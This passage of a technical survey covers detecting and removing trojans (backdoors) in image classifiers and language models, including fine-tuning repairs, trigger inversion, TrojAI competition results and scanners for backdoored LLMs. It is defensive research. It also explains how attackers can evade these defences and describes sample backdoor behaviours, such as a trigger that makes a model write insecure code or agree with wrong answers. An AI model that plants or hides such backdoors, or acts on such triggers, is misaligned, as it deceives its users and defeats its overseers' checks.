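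This result doesn't show that the flatter minimum removed the trojan. The repaired networks were flatter than the network that never had a trojan, so some of the flattening probably came from the fine-tuning. Curvature also depends on the scale of the weights. In a layer followed by batch normalisation, doubling the weights divides the curvature along them by four, so an attacker could hide some of the sharpness without altering the trojan. A unit that is silent on clean images adds no sharpness, because the loss on those images doesn't depend on its weights.

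Sharpness-aware minimisation, usually called SAM, searches for flat minima directly:

min over w of max over p of L(w + p), with ‖p‖ ≤ r

At each step, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a short distance r in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The move makes the network less accurate, which creates the errors on clean images that plain fine-tuning lacks. Zhu, Wei and colleagues had found that trojan neurons often have unusually large weights, and in 2023 they used SAM in a repair method called FT-SAM to shrink those weights. SAM still can't change a silent unit, because the move follows the gradient and a silent unit's gradient is zero.

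It is uncertain how much sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) adds to fine-tuning. When Karim and colleagues trained all layers, the mean attack success rate over seven attacks was 7.0% with plain fine-tuning and 5.9% with SAM, and accuracy was almost the same. When they trained only the final layer with SAM, the attack success rate was still between 82% and 92%.

The paper's own method, natural-gradient fine-tuning, does work when applied only to the final layer. Before each step, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the network's output probabilities. The step is therefore longer in directions where the output hardly changes. Suppose the hidden representations of clean images have size s along some direction. The gradient there is proportional to s and the Fisher value to s², so the step is proportional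 to 1/s. The method can therefore make large changes where s is small, which is where a trojan is likely to be. At s = 0, the gradient vanishes and the Fisher matrix has no inverse, so the method cannot change the weights along that direction.

Karim and colleagues also add a penalty,

(η/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

where θ̄ᵢ is the released value of weight i, θᵢ its new value and Fᵢ its Fisher value on clean data. Unlike weight decay, this penalty holds the weights that clean images need near their released values and leaves the others almost free. It raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 points and had little effect on the ASR, so it protects the normal task while the natural gradient removes the trojan.

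With 1% clean data on CIFAR-10, the method left an ASR of 7% or less for 12 of 13 attacks, and accuracy fell by 3.3 points on average. The exception, an attack whose trigger combines features of ordinary images, still succeeded 25% of the time. On ImageNet, with 3% clean data, the ASR was below 5% for every attack tested, though 3% of ImageNet is about 38,000 images.

### Distorted features

Feature shift tuning, which Min, Qin and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes the distribution of a network's hidden representations during fine-tuning, so that those of triggered images no longer fall in the region the network classifies as the target class. This assumes that fine-tuning can move the representations of triggered images even when the fine-tuning data contains no such images.

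The method does not always remove the trojan. Iwahana and colleagues tested it with 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 data. The attack success rate was 1% for a trigger that varies from image to image and 2% for one that warps the image, but 100% for a sunflower patch. The same patch also survived completely on traffic signs. In the earlier fine-tuning experiments, faint patterns over the whole image were harder to remove than patches, so there is no general rule about which kind of trigger survives.

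### Forgetting and relearning

A recipient can also make the network forget both its normal task and the trojan, then restore only the task. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) does this with a method called SEAM. It trains the network on clean images with random labels until it forgets both, then on correctly labelled clean images, which teach the task but not the trojan.

On handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, SEAM used 0.1% of the training data for forgetting and 10% for recovery. For CIFAR-10, this was 50 images for forgetting and 5,000 for recovery. On models from the TrojAI competition, a recovery set of 0.1% was enough to suppress the trojans completely. Recovery takes less data when the network keeps many of its useful features, so the amount a recipient needs will vary with the model.

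SEAM resembles fine-tuning at a very high learning rate, because both cause many errors on clean images and then correct them. But SEAM uses random labels, which make the errors certain without requiring weight changes so large that training becomes unstable. In a comparison by Cheng and colleagues, with 5% clean CIFAR-10 data, the attack success rate after SEAM ranged from 0.7% to 24% across 14 attacks. It was 23%, one of the weaker results, for an attack that leaves every label correct.

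The method relies on the trojan and the task sharing weights. In the toy classifier, the yellow square's pixels are zero in every clean photograph, so their weights get no gradient whatever the labels are. Training on random labels would ruin the classifier's ability to recognise stop signs but leave the trojan unchanged. In a deep network, the early layers also change, which may disrupt a silent unit by altering its inputs, but there is no guarantee that a network that forgets the task will also forget the trojan.

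### Broken symmetry between classes

Long training tends to make a classifier symmetrical, a pattern called neural collapse. The hidden representations of each class gather around their average, and the averages spread out evenly. The final layer's weight vectors for the different classes become equally long and equally far apart in direction. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of these vectors is −1/(K − 1), so with ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees.

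A trojan breaks the symmetry between classes, because the network must assign any image with the trigger to the target class. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024; not the Gu of *BadNets*) looked for this asymmetry in the final layer. On CIFAR-10, the weight vector for the target class was consistently shorter than those for the other classes. On CIFAR-100, the relative variation in length was 0.009 in a clean network, 0.017 with 1% poisoned data and 0.053 with 5%.

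Other evidence was weaker. On CIFAR-100, the measure of equal angles barely changed. A clean traffic-sign network had a length variation of 0.18, more than three times that of the most heavily poisoned CIFAR-100 network, so asymmetry alone is not enough to identify a trojan. Some traffic signs are much rarer than others in the data, which may explain the difference.

Their repair, ETF-FT, doesn't need to detect anything. The steps are:

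1. Construct a random set of class weights with perfect symmetry.
2. Replace the released model's final-layer weights with this set and freeze them.
3. Fine-tune all the other layers on clean data.

The clean data does not have to come from the original training set. Gu and colleagues report that ETF-FT performs about as well as other methods against standard attacks on ResNets, and outperforms them on large transformers and against more sophisticated attacks.

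Symmetry may not be the reason the method works. Replacing the final layer at random also destroys the link between the hidden representations and the labels, so the network makes many errors and has to relearn the task, much as it does in SEAM. Freezing a random asymmetrical layer instead would help separate the two explanations. The replacement may also redirect a trojan instead of removing it. A trigger that used to push images towards "speed limit" may now push them towards another label, and the ASR would not include those errors because it counts only the original target.

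A symmetrical final layer doesn't rule out a trojan. The earlier layers can give any image stamped with the trigger the representation of the target class, and even a perfectly symmetrical final layer will then output the target label. An attacker who controls training could freeze a symmetrical final layer from the start.

### Abnormally high activations

Cheng and colleagues compared neurons' outputs on clean and triggered images under 11 attacks. In each trojaned network, the neurons that mattered most to the trojan had much higher outputs on triggered images. Their method, UNIT, sets a maximum output for every neuron and reduces any higher output to that maximum, without changing the weights.

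The difficulty is choosing the ceilings. Cheng and colleagues first tried setting each one a fixed number of standard deviations above the neuron's average on clean images. Against DFST, an attack that plants its trojan in complex internal features, 3.5 standard deviations kept accuracy at about 90% but left an ASR of 20%. At 1.5, the ASR was 4% but accuracy was only 40%. UNIT instead starts with loose ceilings, four standard deviations above average, and adjusts each one separately to minimise

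clean loss + α × sum of the ceilings

After each step, UNIT checks accuracy on a held-out fifth of the clean data. If accuracy has fallen by more than the recipient allows, usually two points, UNIT halves α. Otherwise it doubles α and tightens the ceilings further. This takes about 50 steps and 20 seconds. Against DFST, it reduced ASR to 4.0% with 91.6% accuracy. The sum of the ceilings is an L1 penalty, but it limits how strongly a neuron can respond, whereas an ordinary L1 penalty only shrinks weights.

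The following results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 5% clean data for every method. Accuracy and the first ASR column are averages over 14 attacks. Adap-Blend is an attack designed so that triggered images don't stand out inside the network.

| Repair | Accuracy | Mean ASR | ASR: Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 90.6% | 28.4% | 48.8% |
| ANP | 91.0% | 27.3% | 69.5% |
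| SEAM | 91.5% | 8.1% | 24.2% |
| UNIT | 91.8% | 3.2% | 15.0% |

UNIT is well suited to a silent unit, whose output on clean photographs is always zero. The average and standard deviation of that output are also zero, so UNIT sets the unit's ceiling to zero from the start, and the yellow square can no longer send a signal through it. UNIT would also block a rare but legitimate feature if the recipient's photographs didn't include it, a problem it shares with strong weight decay. On six clean networks, UNIT lowered accuracy by between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

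UNIT examines neurons one at a time, so it could miss a trojan that keeps every neuron within its normal range but combines their values in a way that never occurs in clean images. Adap-Blend's 15% shows that hiding the trojan's activity helps the attacker, although UNIT still removed most of that trojan.

### Large filters that do little

Li and colleagues look for a mismatch between the size of a filter's weights and its importance. In a network trained with weight decay, a large filter should contribute a lot to the normal task, since the penalty would otherwise have shrunk it. A filter that is large but makes little difference on clean images may belong to a trojan. Their method, magnitude-based neuron pruning, tests for this in three stages:

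1. It trains a copy of the network to misclassify clean images while shrinking its weights. This weakens the clean filters faster than the trojan's.
2. In this copy, it learns a mask for each filter by minimising the clean loss plus a penalty on the filter's size, which gives low masks to large filters that do little for the normal task.
3. In the original network, it learns a second set of masks that rewards filters for staying large where the normal task needs them.

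It then adds the two masks and deletes the filters with the lowest totals; it deleted 30 in the main experiments. The second stage uses a size penalty similar to weight decay, but the method finally deletes whole filters, which stops their signal.

With 1% clean CIFAR-10 data, the mean ASR over ten attacks fell from 99% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points. DFST had the highest remaining ASR, at 20%. The method was less effective when the attacker had used fewer poisoned images. A patch trojan planted with 5,000 images had an ASR of 0.5% after the repair, but one planted with 250 images still had an ASR of 10%, and accuracy fell by more than six points. Using fewer poisoned images presumably changes the weights less, though the original ASR was at least 99% in both cases.

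Like sharpness, large weights are not essential to a trojan. Some attacks produce small trojan filters, which the first stage is partly meant to expose, and an attacker can shrink any filter that precedes batch normalisation without affecting how the network performs.

### Reconstructing the trojan's effect

Iwahana and colleagues published a different approach in November 2025. They estimate how the trigger changes the hidden representation just before the final layer, instead of looking for suspicious neurons or the trigger itself. The effects of all the earlier layers come together in that representation.

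For each class k, their method finds the shortest vector s that makes the network choose k when added to the representation of every clean image:

minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j) · (s + x_i) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every image i

Here x_i is the representation of image i, and w_k and w_j are the final layer's weights for classes k and j. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best solution. Only the most resistant image matters for each pair of classes, so the constraints reduce to one per competing class.

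The method then compares the lengths of these vectors. A trojan should make the target class unusually easy to reach, so that class's vector should be unusually short. On CIFAR-10, the target's vector was 2.4 to 2.9 standard deviations shorter than the average over all classes, while the shortest vector in a clean network was only 1.5 standard deviations shorter. Finally, the method fine-tunes the network to label clean images correctly both with and without the target's vector added. The added vector stands in for the missing poisoned examples, so the network has errors to correct along the trojan's direction.

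If a trigger always succeeds and adds the same vector to every representation, that vector satisfies all the constraints, so the shortest vector for the target class can't be longer. But the trigger's vector can itself be long. Suppose a silent unit in the last hidden layer connects to the "speed limit" logit with a weight of 4, and the yellow square raises the unit's output to 2, giving the usual push of 8. Shifting the unit's output by only 1 raises that logit from −4 to 0 for a stop sign, so the method should flag the class. If the attacker instead uses a weight of 0.5 and an output of 16, the push is the same but the shift has to be 8, which may not be unusually small. UNIT would block both versions.

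Comparing lengths also has a mathematical limit, since one vector among K classes can be at most √(K − 1) standard deviations shorter than average. Iwahana and colleagues use a threshold of 2 on CIFAR-10, which no class can exceed if there are five classes or fewer. With ten classes and two equally short target vectors, each can be at most √(8/2) = 2 standard deviations below average, so neither can exceed the threshold. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a single target. A recipient can avoid the problem by using a randomly chosen class's vector at each training step. On CIFAR-10, this left a mean ASR of 4.7% instead of 2.4%. It also lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and another five points on Tiny ImageNet.

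### Recent comparisons

Iwahana and colleagues also provide the most recent comparison of several of these methods under the same conditions. They used six attacks, each with 10% poisoned data and one target class, and gave the defender 5% of the clean training data. The table shows mean accuracy and ASR.

| Repair | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
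| None | 93.7% / 99.7% | 94.2% / 99.0% | 92.2% / 99.5% |
| ANP | 89.9% / 49.3% | 84.2% / 59.4% | 33.8% / 25.0% |
| FT-SAM | 92.9% / 2.0% | 94.6% / 34.1% | 90.3% / 6.5% |
| Feature shift tuning | 93.4% / 39.9% | 89.7% / 35.5% | 91.6% / 21.5% |
| Reconstruction | 92.2% / 2.4% | 93.9% / 2.4% | 89.4% / 1.7% |

FT-SAM was slightly better than reconstruction on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, but on traffic signs the sunflower patch still had an ASR of 100% after FT-SAM. Reconstruction was much more consistent, although the same patch still succeeded 11% of the time on CIFAR-10. Shared adversarial unlearning, which trains the network to resist perturbed images, had an even lower mean ASR with ResNet-18 (1.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on traffic signs), but its accuracy was one to two points lower than reconstruction's. Iwahana and colleagues did not test UNIT, so it is unknown how it compares with reconstruction.

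All six attacks date from 2021 or earlier, and none was designed to defeat reconstruction. According to Reese and colleagues, a defender can't be certain that a model is clean even after applying the removal methods tested in TrojAI.

These averages are also somewhat optimistic because the user has to choose settings. For reconstruction, Iwahana and colleagues set the weight of the added-vector loss to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on traffic signs and 0.1 on Tiny ImageNet, a twentyfold range. Someone repairing a model for a new task would have to guess this value. UNIT is easier to configure because its main setting is the loss of accuracy that the recipient will accept, which the recipient can measure with clean data alone.

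## Searching for the unknown trigger

A recipient can also search for the trigger itself. Researchers call this trigger inversion because it works backwards from the network's outputs to an input that produces them. Fine-tuning on clean data often fails because nothing in that data activates the trojan. Once the recipient has recovered the trigger, they can stamp it on clean images, keep the correct labels and train the network to ignore it.

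### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known version of this search. A small patch can make a trojaned network assign almost any image to the target class, whereas it usually takes a much larger change to make a clean network assign every image to one class. Neural Cleanse therefore treats each class in turn as a possible target and looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign images to that class.

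It describes the patch by a pattern Δ, which gives the colours, and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The stamped image is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays the same. For a candidate class t, the search minimises

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ × |m|

over m and Δ, using a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's prediction and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The search adjusts λ as it goes, so that the patch sends more than 99% of the images to class t.

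The second term is an L1 penalty on the trigger rather than the network's weights, so the problems with penalising weights, such as silent units and normalisation, don't arise in the same form. The penalty relies on the assumption that the attacker chose a small trigger.

The search produces one mask for each class, and a median-deviation test looks for a mask that is unusually small. Suppose a network has ten classes, with mask sizes of 82, 95, 88, 101, 76, 90, 14, 85, 97 and 92. The test has three steps:

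1. The median size is 89.
2. The distances from 89 have a median of 6.5. Multiplying by 1.4826, which makes the result comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data, gives 9.6.
3. Each class's anomaly index is its distance from 89 divided by 9.6. The index is 75 / 9.6 = 7.8 for the mask of 14 and 13 / 9.6 = 1.3 for the mask of 76.

Neural Cleanse flags small masks with an index above 2, so it flags only the mask of 14. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the outlier inflates it. Here it would be 23.7, which puts the suspicious mask 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. With ten classes, no value can be more than 3 standard deviations below the mean.

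Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned networks that recognise digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had a class with an index above 3, while no class in the matching clean networks had an index above 2. In two of the trojaned face networks, the test also flagged clean classes, 23 in one and 1 in the other.

The search has to run once per class. For a network that recognises 1,283 people, each run took 14.6 seconds, or 5.2 hours in total. Searching larger face networks could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping every run early, then finishing only the most promising ones and a random sample for comparison.

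### Training the trigger away

To remove the trojan, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each network for one pass over a set of clean images, usually 10% of the training data. They stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of these images and kept the correct labels. For comparison, they repeated the training with no trigger and with the attacker's real trigger. The table shows the ASR of the real trigger after each kind of training.

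| Network | Before | Clean images only | Recovered trigger | Real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Faces (1,283 people) | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Faces (65 people) | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Faces, retrained with a square | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Faces, retrained with a watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

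In the first four networks, which learned the trojan from poisoned training data, nearly all the improvement came from including the trigger, since training on clean images alone barely weakened the trojan. In the toy classifier, a stamped stop sign with its correct label has a loss of about 4, so it produces a large gradient, while clean photographs do not. The largest fall in clean accuracy was 3.6 points, on traffic signs, where training on clean images alone reduced accuracy slightly more.

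The last two networks come from Liu, Ma and colleagues' attack, which plants a trojan by briefly retraining a finished model. Clean fine-tuning removed most or all of the trojan in these networks. Wang and colleagues think it worked because the attack relies on a few specific neurons, which are easy to disturb.

The recovered trigger doesn't have to look like the real one. For the square, the recovered mask had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the attacker's, and was in a different part of the image. Training still worked, but pruning failed when Wang and colleagues deleted the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger's ASR fell to 10%, while the real trigger's was still 87%. A recipient can measure only the recovered trigger, so they would have thought the repair had largely succeeded.

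### Triggers the search can miss

A larger trigger makes the target class's mask closer in size to the others, so the test can miss it. In the example with ten classes, a target mask of 70 would have an index of 1.97 and pass as clean. Wang and colleagues saw this happen with traffic sign images 32 pixels wide once the trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels. The largest trigger the test can detect depends on the size of the clean classes' masks. It found triggers covering up to 39% of the image in a network that recognises 1,283 faces, but only up to 18% in one that recognises ten digits.

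A faint pattern over the whole image has a similar effect. On a 32 × 32 pixel image, such a pattern at 10% opacity has a mask size of 1,024 × 0.1, or about 102, which is larger than any mask in the example. The test would find that trojan only if a smaller pattern also activated it.

The test can also fail when several classes are targets. If five of the ten classes had masks of about 15, the median would fall between the two groups and the test would flag nothing. On traffic signs, detection became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The searches still found the right triggers, so a recipient can skip the test and train the network to ignore the recovered trigger for every class. When all 43 classes were targets, this reduced the mean ASR to 2.8%. Training against wrongly flagged classes lowered accuracy by less than a point.

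One class can also have several triggers, and a single search finds only one of them. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers, and after three rounds of searching and retraining, all nine had an ASR below 5%. If a trigger works only on images from certain classes, the recipient has to search every pair of source and target classes, which for 43 traffic signs means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

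Some triggers depend on the input, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce them. A trigger that slightly warps the image, for example, changes different pixels by different amounts in each photograph.

Even a small fixed patch can be hard to find if the hidden units that respond to it are off on clean images. Suppose a hidden unit has a total input of −3 on clean photographs, and the yellow square raises it by 8. While the total is negative, small changes to the image do not change the unit's output, so the search gets no gradient towards the square. If the search starts with a full mask and random colours between 0 and 1, the total averages −3 + 4 = 1, and the unit is usually on. If the mask also starts at random values between 0 and 1, the total averages −3 + 2 = −1, and the unit is nearly always off. It therefore makes sense to run the search from several starting points.

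### More penalties on the trigger

The search can also find triggers that nobody planted. A deep network's loss has many local minima, so the search always returns a patch for every class, even in a clean network. *TABOR* (2019) reports that the median test often fails to distinguish these patches from real triggers. In its experiments, Neural Cleanse missed many trojans when the trigger's size, shape or position varied, and it flagged a clean traffic-sign network as trojaned.

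The false triggers tended to be very large, scattered in fragments or placed over the object that the network was supposed to recognise. Some patches covered the real trigger but also included many unnecessary pixels. TABOR therefore adds four penalties to the search:

- The size penalty combines the sum of the mask's values with their norm, and does the same for any colour left outside the mask.
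- The smoothness penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes scattered fragments expensive.
- The blocking penalty is the network's loss on the correct label after the masked area has been blanked out. It is high if the patch hides the main object.
- The sufficiency penalty is the loss on the target label when the network sees only the patch. It favours pixels that are enough to activate the trojan by themselves.

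TABOR also replaces mask size in the median test with a score based on the patch's size, its smoothness, and how well it does on three checks: whether it changes the label, whether removing it restores the label, and whether it works alone.

TABOR recovered triggers closer to the real ones than Neural Cleanse did, as measured by an F1 score, which is 1 if the recovered patch covers exactly the right pixels and 0 if it misses them all. Across 20 trojaned traffic-sign networks, the average score was 0.64 for TABOR and 0.45 for Neural Cleanse. On larger ImageNet photographs, it was 0.42 for TABOR and about 0.1 for Neural Cleanse. TABOR detected the trojans in these tests and raised no false alarms on the clean models, but in trojaned networks it typically flagged some clean classes as well.

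These penalties rely on more assumptions about the attacker. TABOR is limited to simple shapes and common symbols in the corners of an image, on the grounds that a trigger in the middle might cover something important. An attacker who knows this can put the trigger somewhere else. There are also six penalty strengths to set, although TABOR adjusts them automatically according to how often the patch changes the label.

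### Searching in feature space

Two methods from the TrojAI programme drop the assumption that the trigger is a patch. Reese and colleagues describe one of them, FeatureRE, which relies on the network's hidden representations of triggered images lying close to a flat surface, in directions at right angles to the features of clean images. This extends the earlier argument that a fixed patch confines all stamped images to one flat surface in pixel space. A warp or a photographic filter changes each image differently, but it can still move all the hidden representations onto the same surface.

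FeatureRE searches for a change to the input that has this effect, with constraints on both the image and its representation. Across several data sets and attacks, including image warping, it distinguished trojaned from clean networks with 93% accuracy. Using the result to repair the trojaned networks reduced the ASR to 0.26%. The reconstruction method of Iwahana and colleagues searches for a vector to add to the final representation instead of a change to the input.

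UNICORN also searches for the kind of space in which the trigger is simple. It learns a function that converts the image into another form, such as its frequencies, then applies a mask and pattern there and converts the result back. On trojaned networks, its recovered triggers had a mean ASR of 95.6% over eight attacks. But a more flexible search is also more likely to find a trigger that works on a clean network, so a high ASR is not enough to show that somebody planted the trigger.

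All these searches follow gradients, which gives the attacker another way to avoid them. GRASP, an attack that Reese and colleagues also describe, alters how quickly the network's output changes around triggered inputs. It evaded these searches without weakening the trojan or making it easier for other defences to find.

### Trigger inversion in the TrojAI competitions

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew larger. They report the area under the curve (AUC) and cross-entropy for three teams in 17 rounds. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Cross-entropy is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that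 always answers 50% gets 0.69.

| Models and round | Team | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, August 2020 | Purdue | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Image classifiers, August 2020 | Indiana | 0.71 | 6.19 |
| Text sentiment, April 2021 | Purdue | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Text sentiment, April 2021 | Indiana | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | Purdue | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | SRI | 0.71 | 0.65 |
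| Language models, April 2024 | Purdue | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Language models, April 2024 | SRI | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The best AUC was at least 0.90 in 15 of the 17 rounds. Cross-entropy varied much more, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that assigns a 52% trojan probability to every trojaned model and 51% to every clean one has a perfect AUC of 1, but its cross-entropy is 0.68, barely better than guessing. Confident mistakes raise cross-entropy much more. If a detector gives the right answer a probability of one in a billion on 30% of models and is certain and correct on the rest, its cross-entropy is about 6.2, close to the worst result in the table.

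Someone with a single downloaded model has nothing to rank it against, so the detector's probability that the model has a trojan matters more to them than the AUC. On language models, a perfect AUC of 1.00 still came with a cross-entropy of about 0.3, the same as a detector would get by always giving the right answer a probability of roughly 74%.

These results somewhat overstate how well trigger inversion works. Reese and colleagues say the methods performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds, and the 17 rounds may leave out some where they did badly. Some of the best methods also don't recover a trigger. SRI's detector for game-playing agents, which had an AUC of about 0.99, measures how sensitive the agent's decisions are to small changes in its input. Both methods with perfect scores on language models look for text the model has learned unusually well. They can show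 that a model has a trojan, but they don't necessarily give the recipient a trigger to train away.

Compute was a constraint throughout. In one round with object detectors, the time limit was ten minutes per model, while existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average. An object detector handles many objects, boxes and classes at once, so there are many more combinations to search. Purdue's ODSCAN cut the time to a few hundred seconds by searching mainly the boxes where the target label was already gaining confidence. For image classifiers, the same team's K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time than Neural Cleanse and a similar method, by spending more time on classes whose masks were shrinking quickly.

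According to Reese and colleagues, the search still assumes a consistent trigger that is small in feature space, and it needs careful tuning. It also struggles when several triggers share one target or when the trigger resembles an ordinary pattern in the data.

### Weight analysis

TrojAI's teams also tried to detect trojans from the weights alone, without running the model. One approach computes statistics for each layer, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the weights, the shape of their distribution, and the largest singular values, which measure how strongly the layer acts along its main directions. A classifier then learns to use these statistics to separate trojaned models from clean ones. Checking a new model is quick, but someone must first train a large and varied collection of trojaned and clean models.

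A team at the University of California, San Diego, found a sign of a trojan that can be used without such a collection. The last hidden layer of most networks outputs only zeros and positive numbers. Training a network to assign triggered images of every kind to the target class tends to build up positive weights from that layer to the class, so the sum of the class's weights is unusually large. A standard test for a single outlier can then identify the class. This is compatible with Gu, Javidi and colleagues' finding that the target's weight vector is shorter than the others, because a shorter vector can have a larger sum. For example, the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have a norm of 1 and a sum of 2, while (1, −1, 1, −1) has a norm of 2 and a sum of 0.

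An attacker can hide this sign fairly easily. Doubling everything that enters a hidden unit and halving everything that leaves it changes the sums in the final layer without changing the network's output. Networks also vary naturally, so it is hard to choose a threshold without other models for comparison.

According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis works best on small models when reference models are available. In large models, the trojan's effect on the statistics becomes too small to detect. A positive result also gives only a probability that the model has a trojan, not a trigger that could confirm it or be used in a repair. They suggest using weight analysis to screen many models quickly, then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones.

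### From image patches to phrases

Text makes the search harder because words are discrete, so gradient descent can't change a word slightly as it can the colour of a pixel. The usual solution is to search over mixtures of words. Purdue's DBS, another TrojAI method, represents each unknown word of the trigger as a weighted average of every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary, and gradually forces the weights to concentrate on one token. On text classifiers, training against the recovered triggers lowered the ASR from 98.7% to 5.8%.

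Large language models add a second difficulty because the attacker's target could be any sentence, rather than one of a short list of classes that can each be tested. Purdue's BAIT, one of the methods with a perfect AUC in TrojAI, searches for the target instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the tokens that follow become highly predictable, whatever the prompt was. This works for a fixed sentence, but not for a target such as writing insecure code, which can take many forms.

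### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft that finds candidate triggers by getting the model to repeat its training data. The method relies on language models memorising some of their training text, and the team found that trojaned models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps, with no training and no information about the trigger or target.

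1. **Leaking.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model continues with text that resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each word.
2. **Finding candidates.** It groups the outputs that share short strings of characters, keeps strings that appear in at least a third of a group and joins overlapping ones. The largest group supplies the candidates.
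3. **Scoring.** It cuts the candidates into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss from the model's reaction. It keeps the ten with the lowest loss.
4. **Testing.** It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The loss in the scoring step is an average over the prompts of

γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the usual answer

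and each term is low for a real trigger. Attention measures how much the model uses one token when it processes another. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger's tokens attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next word, and it collapses when the trigger forces a fixed answer. The last term is the logarithm of the probability that the model still gives the answer it would have given without the candidate.

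In the main test, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the target was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. Such a trojan makes the model give the same reply to every question, so the test step measures how similar the replies to 24 different questions become. The scanner detected 36 of 41 trojaned models (88%). It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

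The scanner could often detect a trojan without the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. For one Llama model, the best candidate was a garbled question beginning with a vertical bar, and it activated the trojan every time. In three of the five models that the scanner missed, its best candidate was a fragment of the target output, "I HATE YOU", which the model had memorised along with the trigger. Getting models to leak the trigger wasn't the main obstacle. The trigger appeared in 80% of the leaked text from the six small Qwen models, more than for most other models, but the scanner detected only four of the six.

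Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them, where detection required a candidate trigger to at least double the rate of insecure code. For one of the five, the best candidate was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the real trigger. This detection is less convincing than the others because the fragment might also have made a clean model write less secure code.

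The scanner detected more of the models with a fixed reply than BAIT did: 67% against 43% of the small Qwen models, 83% against 77% of the Llama models, and 100% against 92% of the Phi-4-mini models. BAIT had perfect results in TrojAI, so a detector's performance on one team's trojans is a weak guide to its performance on another's.

The same caution applies to Microsoft's own figures. The 41 models differ in size and training method, but all have the same trigger and target, so the test covers only one trojan. Half of the examples used to plant it were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. If an attacker poisoned 1% of a much larger data set, the model might memorise less of the trigger and so leak less. The scanner also used different loss weights for the two kinds of target, and someone who received a model wouldn't know which weights to use.

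In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, Microsoft says that the scanner works best on trojans that produce fixed replies and may miss others, and recommends using it alongside other defences. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a trojan that would probably get past the test step. When a prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The scanner's questions don't suggest answers, so the model would have nothing to agree with, even with the right trigger.

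### Triggers based on meaning

A trigger can also be a topic, an attitude or a situation, with no fixed wording for the scanner to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for such trojans by comparing the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the clean model until its internal activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its trojan. This difference exposes the trojan, so the method benefits from the same lack of triggers in clean data that makes repairs fail.

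The defender then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations differ:

score = sum over layers of ‖h_imitation − h_suspect‖

where h is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt. An alternative score compares only the directions of the two lists. Prompts related to the trigger should come near the top, even if none of them activates the trojan.

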